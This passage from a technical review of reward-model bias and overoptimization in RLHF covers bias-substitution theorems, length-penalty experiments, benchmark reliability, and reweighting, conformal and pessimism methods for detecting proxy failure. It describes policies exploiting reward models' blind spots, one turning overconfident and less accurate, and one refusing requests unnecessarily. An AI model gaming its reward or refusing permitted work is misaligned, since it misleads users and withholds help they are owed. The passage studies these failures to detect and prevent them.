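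| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Average confidence, before and after | Average true value, before and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | overcorrection |

Under the first policy, longer answers are less accurate, so rewarding length reduced accuracy and removing the reward helps. Under the last policy, longer answers are more accurate, perhaps because they include the working, so rewarding length raised accuracy even though length has no value of its own. Removing the reward then lowers the true value, and subtracting only half of the length term still lowers it from 1.5 to 1.25.

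A benchmark score can depend only on the benchmark answers, their features, their true values and the two reward models' scores. These are the same in all four cases, so ranking accuracy, win rates, correlation with the true objective, measures of distance between reward functions and any other calculation based on them also give the same results. More answers from the same distribution don't help. The true objective is fixed and known here, unlike in the earlier argument about two objectives that agree on all past data. The four cases differ only in which answers the reference policy tends to give.

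In the published construction, confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, although the word "substitution" suggests that a second bias grows. The fall still meets the definition, which covers a change in either direction. If we set the correlation between length and confidence to −0.5 instead, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 and the rest of the proof still works.

The theorem also requires that the benchmark answers not come from the reference policy. If they do, developers who know β can reweight the answers by exp(U/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example, by a common rule of thumb, 10,000 reweighted answers are equivalent to about 1,350 answers from the policy optimized against the corrected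 model when β = 1, and to about three when β = 0.5.

### Rankings and benchmark choice

Ranking accuracy can miss a problem even when developers know the reference policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy only by whether the reward model puts each pair of answers in the right order. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the optimized policy as halving the KL penalty. Removing a bias usually changes the scale of the scores too. In the example, their standard deviation on the benchmark falls from 1.73 to 1.41. Developers can detect this change if they report the spread of the scores as well as the rankings.

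The benchmark also affects the correction. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model's score included the square of the length. On a benchmark of answers of average length, the estimated weight on length was 1, and the correction lowered the true value by 0.10. When the benchmark answers were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated weight was −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length, which happened to raise the true value by 0.14.

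### What the optimized policies can reveal

Theorem 3.10 is the positive counterpart. It shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then measure the average true value and the average of every other bias under both. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which distinguish the outcomes by these quantities. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure. It doesn't make the measurements easier, since developers still need the true values of new answers.

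Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n selection or a short training run, on at least two reference policies of different origins. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user), and counting a bias as changed only if the difference exceeds its margin of error. Tracking many biases makes it more likely that one will appear to have changed by chance, but they accept these false alarms to miss fewer real changes.

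A good benchmark result covers only the biases that developers tracked, and there may be many others. Zifan Wang and colleagues audited the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, ten raised the reward model's score although a language-model judge rated them negatively. These included invented supporting details and triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to track.

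The method also compares only averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers more confident and the other half equally less confident. And it counts a feature as a bias only if the feature contributes nothing to the true value. Length often contributes something, since a longer answer can contain more information, so the method would not count excessive reliance on a feature like length as substitution.

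### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To test whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the same Skywork reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's reward and trained with four random seeds at each setting.

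| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

After training with the penalty, the model answered far fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write the answer itself, yet it became slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy and confidence barely changed when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. Developers who looked only at length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

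Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the policy made its answers more confident instead of longer. Earlier studies had found that reward models score confident answers higher, and a length penalty discourages hedging. The experiment is better evidence of the harm than of this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 came from the fall in accuracy and only four from the rise in confidence. The researchers also didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence among the optimized policy's own answers, or whether the penalty led to more refusals.

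The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the evidence of overconfidence under the weaker penalty was borderline statistically significant. The experiment covered one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Miao and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, used a similar length penalty with three other language models and found a different side effect. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policy was too cautious and refused requests unnecessarily. They showed this only through examples and didn't measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

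A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But when the models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with response length. An earlier abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* made the stronger claim that the direction of the association reversed when human and machine judges disagreed. In the training experiment, the penalty had no consistent effect on how often the model abandoned its answers when users objected.

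### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt, with and without each correction. The first, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all the answers and subtracts it. The second, by Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it.

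On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the first correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Those figures combine answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the reward models the correlation changed from positive to negative.

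Suppose questions that need longer answers also tend to get higher scores, but length makes no difference among answers to the same question. A curve of score against length, fitted to all the answers, will rise with length. Subtracting that curve from the scores penalizes the longer answers to each question, so best-of-n starts to select shorter ones.

The effects on quality were small. On AlpacaEval, answers selected with the first correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against the original selection, depending on which of the five reward models was used. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than a point for the others. The second correction did better on AlpacaEval for four reward models, with win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%, but its 46.2% for the fifth was the lowest win rate in the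 comparison. Three of the researchers, including Lamparth and Fein, had helped develop the second correction, and they used the first without tuning it for each reward model.

A better score on the same data would have revealed the remaining length bias, because developers can calculate the within-prompt correlation from the same benchmark answers. These results therefore don't directly illustrate the impossibility theorem. However, the better score would not have predicted the effect on quality, because the reward model with the largest reversal, from 0.088 to −0.228, was one of the two whose selected answers improved.

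The paper also surveys 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models and in methods that learn directly from preferences. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve others tested the optimized policy and reported an improvement, but didn't track enough other biases to distinguish a clean success from a contaminated one. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 reported the evidence that Theorem 3.10 requires, so readers can't tell from the published results which corrections were clean successes, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

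### Do benchmark scores predict policy quality?

Theorem 3.9 proves that identical benchmark results can lead to opposite outcomes, but not that they often do. Like the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, it relies on cases constructed for the proof. To find out how informative benchmarks are in practice, researchers have to optimize policies against many reward models and compare the results.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of policies optimized against it. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wen's team trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each, using the other reward models in turn as the true objective. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The rank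 correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies with different regret. Adding more responses per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

The weaker correlation for PPO fits the earlier results on how far each search can move. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gives a similar explanation, describing best-of-n as more localized and stable than PPO.

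Other comparisons are less favourable to benchmarks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored highest on RewardBench, while 70-billion-parameter models did best at choosing the best of 16 answers. Several reward models clearly beat the baseline on both tests, but only one produced a better policy overall under PPO. Lamparth and colleagues add that the reward model with the top RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. This is weak evidence of a reversed ranking, because the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points, each policy came from a single run, and training with the larger reward models used a smaller KL penalty.

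*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies after training. This is compatible with the positive correlation that Wen and colleagues found. Some of their reward models were trained on very noisy labels, so differences in quality were probably large enough to show up on any reasonable benchmark. Among the best models, the remaining differences in score may reflect how well each model suits the benchmark's answers.

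The match between the reward model and the policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer benchmark and also used reward models to train policies. Reward models that came from a different model family than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but did worse when used for PPO training. This is consistent with Theorem 3.9, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy, although the experiment varied the reward models instead.

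Even with a good match, small differences in benchmark scores aren't informative. Six of the well-matched reward models in *RewardBench 2* had benchmark scores between 59.9 and 68.7, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. The reward model with the highest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 59.8, while one with a benchmark score almost nine points lower produced a policy that scored 60.1. Benchmark scores are therefore more useful for rejecting poor reward models than for choosing among good ones.

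## What can be certified about the new inputs, with few or no new labels?

Beyond benchmark results, developers can often compute how much more probable the search makes each answer, and they can draw any number of unlabelled answers from the optimized policy. They can then sometimes bound the error on T, or at least find out that they can't, before anyone labels a new answer.

### Reweighting the old labels

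If developers know the density ratio w(x), they can use importance weighting to estimate the target error from the labels they already have. They multiply each held-out case's error e(x) by w(x) and average the results. By the covariate-shift formula, the expected value of this average is exactly err_T(U).

In the earlier blind-spot example, the evaluator was wrong on 2% of the answers and gave those answers its highest scores. For best-of-16, the density ratio depends only on how an answer's score ranks among the reference policy's answers to the same question. Developers can estimate that rank without new labels by generating and scoring more answers. Across 10,000 labelled cases, the unweighted error rate is 2%, but weighting each case by its density ratio raises it to about 28%, plus or minus roughly four points. The developers could therefore have predicted the failure from their old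 test data.

Reweighting the old labels makes the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb, the effective sample size, divides the number of labels by 1 + χ²(T‖S). For best-of-16 the divisor is about 8.3, so 10,000 old labels give about as much precision as 1,200 labels from T. The rule assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors. In the blind-spot example, the wrong answers have the largest weights, and the old labels give only as much precision as about 530 new ones.

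Old labels become less useful much faster when answers are long. If many words each contribute a little to the logarithm of the density ratio, that logarithm is roughly normally distributed, so 1 + χ² is e raised to twice the KL divergence. At 2 nats, 10,000 old labels are about as informative as 180 new ones. At 4 nats, the figure given earlier for a 400-word answer, they are about as informative as three.

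Developers can sometimes see that the method has failed by checking the weights, which should average 1 over a large sample from S. Suppose the optimized policy gives a harmful answer half the time, and that answer had a one-in-a-million chance under S. A sample of 10,000 cases will almost certainly not include it. Every other answer has a weight of one half, so the weights average 0.5, which shows that half of T is missing from the sample. Many practitioners rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning. If S gives an answer zero probability, there is no old label for that answer to weight.

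### Retraining the reward model with weights

Ackermann and colleagues use the same weights to retrain the reward model. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model to the original comparisons, so it needs no new labels.

Their main theorem bounds how far the refitted model falls short of the best reward model for the current policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in loss is at most

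4W · ℜ + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and W is the largest weight. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random labels. For ordinary classes, this complexity shrinks as N grows, so with enough data the refitted model approaches the best one available. Ordinary training on S has no such guarantee when the model is misspecified.

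The difficulty is that W can be large, because a comparison involves two answers and its weight is the product of their density ratios. If each ratio can reach 16, W is 256. The researchers had 278,496 comparisons, and with δ = 5% the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss once W passes about 194. The effective sample size falls just as quickly. For pairs of best-of-16 answers, 10,000 old comparisons count as about 150.

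In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by taking a version of the density ratio that can't exceed 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. No comparison then counts more than 0.23% extra, and one that has become a million times rarer counts only 1.4% less. This reduces variance, but the weights barely shift the training data toward T, and the theorem no longer applies.

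On a summarization task with three random seeds, the full method still raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.6%, and from 57.0% to 70.4% with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. But these gains include the effect of changing the KL penalty, which accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in the earlier single-run comparison. In that comparison, one round of refitting added only about one percentage point to the gain from the penalty change alone. The small artificial task described earlier, where the researchers used the full weights, is better evidence for the correction itself.

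### Intervals with a stated chance of being right

A developer can't tell from an average error how far to trust a particular score. Conformal prediction gives each score an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and it works with any proxy.

In the simplest version, the new input comes from S. The developer computes the size of the proxy's error on each of n held-out cases and sorts the errors. With n = 99 and a 90% target, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, q, and reports the interval from U(x) − q to U(x) + q. The new case's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 old errors, so it is no larger than q at least 90% of the time.

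After a shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues solved this in 2019 for a known density ratio, and *KMM-CP* (2026) restates their theorem. The method weights each old error in proportion to its input's density ratio. It assigns the new input's weight to an infinitely large error, because the real error is unknown. The developer then finds the smallest q for which errors up to q hold at least 90% of the total weight. The resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on T, provided that T lies within the support of S.

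If the new input's own weight is more than 10% of the total, no finite q is large enough and the interval is infinite. With 10,000 old cases, this happens when the density ratio exceeds about 1,100. Best-of-16 cannot cause this, because its ratio is at most 16.

A finite interval can still be too wide to be useful. In the blind-spot example, suppose the evaluator's error is close to 0 on ordinary answers and close to 1 in the blind spot. The unweighted method would give very narrow intervals, which would miss the true value 28% of the time under best-of-16. In the weighted method, large errors hold more than 10% of the weight, so q is near 1. The resulting intervals are correct, but they include both 0 and 1, so they don't help anyone decide whether an answer is right. The 90% is also an average over T, so the intervals might fail much more often for one kind of answer than for others.

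Without weights, a developer can use total variation distance instead. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds during reinforcement learning, proves that coverage falls by no more than this distance plus a small correction for sample size. The distance for best-of-16 is 0.78, so a 90% guarantee falls to about 12%. Actual coverage can be much higher. When thresholds set on school mathematics were applied to hard science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. The paper also recommends recalibrating the thresholds at each training checkpoint, which requires new labels.

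A developer can also prepare for several shifts in advance. The method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage for every density ratio in a class that the developer specifies. For example, the class could include the ratios for best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-8, and the developer could choose among these searches later. If the class includes every possible shift, the coverage is no longer exactly the stated level.

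### When the training data choose the test inputs

The weighted method assumes that the labelled cases and the new inputs are independent. This is true if developers set some labels aside, train the proxy on the others, and let the search use only the trained proxy. But labels are often too scarce to divide. If the same cases train the proxy and calibrate its intervals, they influence which inputs the search produces, and the guarantee no longer holds. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

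The method works out, for every training case, what the search would have done without it. Suppose the engineer has trained a model on measured proteins and designed a new one. To test whether a brightness y belongs in the interval, the method adds the new protein to the data as if its measured brightness were y. It then leaves out one of the original proteins, retrains the model on the rest, and works out the distribution of designs that this model would have led to. The omitted protein's weight is its density ratio under that distribution. After repeating this for every protein, the method keeps y if the new protein's error is not too large compared with the weighted errors of the others.

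The intervals have the stated coverage for any model and any sample size, as long as no possible training set would lead the search outside the support of S. With 96 training proteins and 111 possible values of y, the computation takes more than 10,000 model fits, but only 97 for ridge regression and some similar models.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a set of 8,192 related fluorescent proteins whose brightness was already known, so they could check every design. They trained a model on between 96 and 384 of the proteins and chose designs with probability proportional to exp(λ · U), the same form that a KL penalty of strength 1/λ produces. Over 2,000 trials at each setting, the 90% intervals for blue fluorescence had close to 90% coverage, and never more than 92.4%. However, the intervals widened as λ grew, and with little training data and λ = 6, many of them spanned the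 whole range of brightness in the dataset.

These intervals can show when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, the model predicted brighter and brighter proteins as λ increased, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop. But beyond λ = 2, it became less common for the whole interval to lie above the brightness of a natural parent protein.

A second experiment was on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It had over eight million labelled sequences, enough to set some aside for calibration, and coverage was again close to 90%. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designs received infinite intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest stopping at λ = 4 or 5, before infinite intervals become common.

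Protein design suits the method unusually well because the engineer often knows the exact distribution of the training sequences and chooses the distribution of the designs, so the density ratios are exact. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the difficulty of computing these ratios in high-dimensional spaces has limited the practical use of conformal methods under shift. The paper's own method starts from a policy that already meets the safety requirement.

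When a search collects labels as it goes, each new input depends on all the data so far. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends conformal theory to such searches. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that a separate density ratio for each sample doesn't account for this dependence, so a developer who simply reweights each round's data lacks the guarantee. Other methods avoid density ratios by widening the prediction intervals after they miss the true label and narrowing them after they contain it. These methods need a steady supply of true labels, and according to *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), their guarantees are for shifts that the learner didn't cause.

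### What unlabelled answers can reveal

Many developers can't compute density ratios but can collect unlabelled answers from T. Garg and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, determining a classifier's accuracy on such inputs is as hard as finding the best classifier for them. Any method that predicts target accuracy from unlabelled data therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. The two-objectives argument gives the same result for inputs outside the support.

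Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method that did better than earlier ones on several benchmarks. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error (2% of inputs if the error is 2%), then uses the share of target inputs below that threshold as the predicted target error. This is reasonable when a shift makes inputs harder and the model less confident, but a search for high scores favors inputs on which the model is more confident. In the blind-spot example, almost all the verdicts returned by best-of-16 are confident, so the method would predict an error near zero when the true error is 28%.

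Developers can get a guarantee if they know what kind of rule the true objective follows. Suppose an answer is acceptable up to some length and unacceptable beyond it, but nobody knows the limit. In the past data, every answer of up to 300 words is acceptable and every answer of 320 words or more is not. All the length limits that fit these data classify answers the same way, except those between 300 and 320 words long. If only 1% of the optimized policy's answers fall in that gap, an evaluator that uses any of these limits is wrong on at most 1% of the policy's answers.

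Klivans and colleagues developed this idea into a framework called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled inputs from S and unlabelled inputs from T, and must either return a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error on T or refuse. When the two input distributions are the same, it must return a classifier with high probability, which rules out a learner that always refuses. Their algorithms run efficiently for some simple classes, including linear classifiers when the source inputs follow a normal distribution. Some of the tests used to decide whether to refuse compare the averages and correlations of features in the two samples.

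Passing the test certifies that the rules in the chosen class that fit the old data also agree on the new inputs, but not that the class contains the true objective. If a policy in the length example always writes 1,000 words, none of its answers fall in the gap and the test passes. But users might want documents of that length even though they dislike padded answers of 400 words, and the evaluator would then be wrong every time. In the HΔH bound, the test controls the divergence, but a small λ is still an assumption.

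A failed test means only that the learner can't give a guarantee. Optimized policies will often fail the test, since optimization is meant to change which answers occur.

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a less drastic response: abstain only on the doubtful inputs. Their algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with the current one on the source data but disagrees with it on many target inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees on many of the remaining inputs. In the length example, it would abstain on answers between 300 and 320 words.

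If the true rule belongs to a class with VC dimension d, and there are n labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs, then the share of target inputs that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of source inputs on which it abstains are both small, of order √(d/n) apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the target inputs after studying the classifier, so it also covers a search that exploits the classifier's mistakes.

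Nothing limits how often the classifier abstains on T. If the search has moved entirely to unfamiliar answers, the classifier may abstain on all of them. This is likely with a large neural network, which can usually fit the old labels and still classify new inputs in almost any way, so there is nearly always a rival. Developers also have to decide what happens after an abstention. They could return an answer from the reference policy, which would keep the system to familiar answers but lose some of the search's gains.

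### Lowering uncertain scores

Developers can give an unfamiliar answer a lower score instead of refusing to score it. This is the pessimism described earlier, and it requires a measure of how uncertain the reward model is. Developers usually train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as that measure.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one formula that covers the main ways of combining their scores. It treats an answer's reward r as a random quantity and imagines an adversary who can make low rewards more likely, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original distribution. If that cost has the same strength β as the policy's KL penalty, the adjusted score is

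−β · ln E[ exp(−r/β) ]

This approaches the average of the ensemble's scores as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β nears zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), so developers can use σ²/(2β) as a default penalty instead of tuning another setting.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at 0, for an average of 0.8. The formula gives 0.70 when β = 1 and 0.16 when β = 0.1, so the two low scores matter far more when the KL penalty is weak. The normal approximation gives about −0.09 in the second case, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because they have too few models to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The paper is theoretical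 and doesn't test whether the default penalty improves a policy.

An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 2% of answers, independently of the others, and developers use the lowest score. All five overrate only about three answers in a billion, so best-of-16 almost never returns one of them. But if the models share half of their mistakes, they all overrate the same 1% of answers, and best-of-16 returns one of these about 15% of the time. The disagreement on these answers is zero, so the formula doesn't lower their scores at any value of β.

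Uncertainty estimates have the same problem as the scores they are meant to correct, because developers usually validate them on S. Suppose a reward model gives a lower limit for each answer's value, and the true value is above that limit for 95% of held-out answers. The limit is a new proxy, and a search that maximizes it will favour answers for which it is too high. If the 5% of answers whose true value falls below the limit also have the highest limits, best-of-16 returns one of them 56% of the time. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* acknowledges that pessimism works only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty. Good calibration on S can't establish this for the answers the search later finds.

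Pessimism can still help without a certificate. To exploit a pessimistic score, a search has to find answers that the ensemble scores too high with confidence, and these may be much rarer than answers that a single model scores too high.

### Keeping the policy within the data

Developers can also try to stop the policy from producing unfamiliar answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the reward model to predict the next token of the answers in its training data as well as to score them. If the policy chooses a token that these predictions rule out, the method gives that choice the worst possible value. It doesn't change the values of other choices, whereas a KL penalty also discourages the policy from using familiar answers more often.

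Their experiments support the idea that reward models are less reliable outside their data. They compared answers from throughout training with answers from the initial policy, using a larger gold model's rankings as the truth. The proxy ranked 75.91% of pairs correctly when the answers used only supported tokens and 58.10% when they didn't, losing about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as training continued, so they may also have been harder to rank for other reasons.

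With reward models of three sizes, the true reward kept rising under the new method, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized. The new method also moved further from the initial policy in KL divergence than policies with a KL penalty could without losing true reward. A gold model supplied the true reward in these experiments, and Dai and colleagues caution that human preferences vary more.

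In an idealized setting, the policy provably improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. But "best" means scoring highest under the reward model, so the policy can still exploit a blind spot within the training data, as in the example where the evaluator overrates 2% of ordinary answers.

Support is also a weak limit in practice. A language model gives every token a positive probability, so developers have to treat probabilities below a cut-off as zero. With a cut-off of 1%, a 400-token answer could pass at every token and still have a probability as low as 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ under the model, so the method puts no useful cap on the density ratio of whole answers. The model used to determine support also learned from S, so its predictions may be poor after an unusual opening.

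### Labelling a few new answers

The simplest and most reliable method is to draw answers at random from the optimized policy, have someone determine their true values, and count the proxy's errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 labels are enough to estimate the average error on T to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, however far the policy has moved. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, those 185 labels are far more useful than the 10,000 old ones.

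Developers need only 29 correct verdicts in a row to show that the error rate is below 10%. Rare failures take many more labels. After 185 answers without a harmful one, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.6%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful.

Combining the proxy's scores with new labels can give a more precise estimate of the average true value on T than the labels alone. Developers can compute the proxy's average score over a very large number of answers from T, then use the labelled ones to estimate how much that average overstates the true value. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for true values on T and 0.1 for the proxy's errors. With 185 labels, the standard error is then about 0.007, compared with 0.022 for the labels alone. The correction removes the proxy's average bias even if the proxy is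 poor on T. But if the proxy's errors vary more than the true values do, averaging the labels alone is more precise.

These results apply only to the policy that produced the answers. If the search continues, T changes and the labels no longer come from it. After a small step, developers can still use the labels by reweighting them. For example, after one best-of-2 selection from the labelled policy, 185 reweighted labels are as informative as about 139 new ones. After a large step, developers have to label again.

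Testing several checkpoints also takes more labels per checkpoint than testing one. If developers test 20 checkpoints and want all 20 estimates to be within 10 points with 95% confidence overall, they need 335 labels per checkpoint, or 6,700 in total. Because that confidence covers all 20 estimates together, they can use the results to choose which checkpoint to keep. If they also use the labels to retrain the reward model, they need to test the new model on a new sample from the policy it produces.
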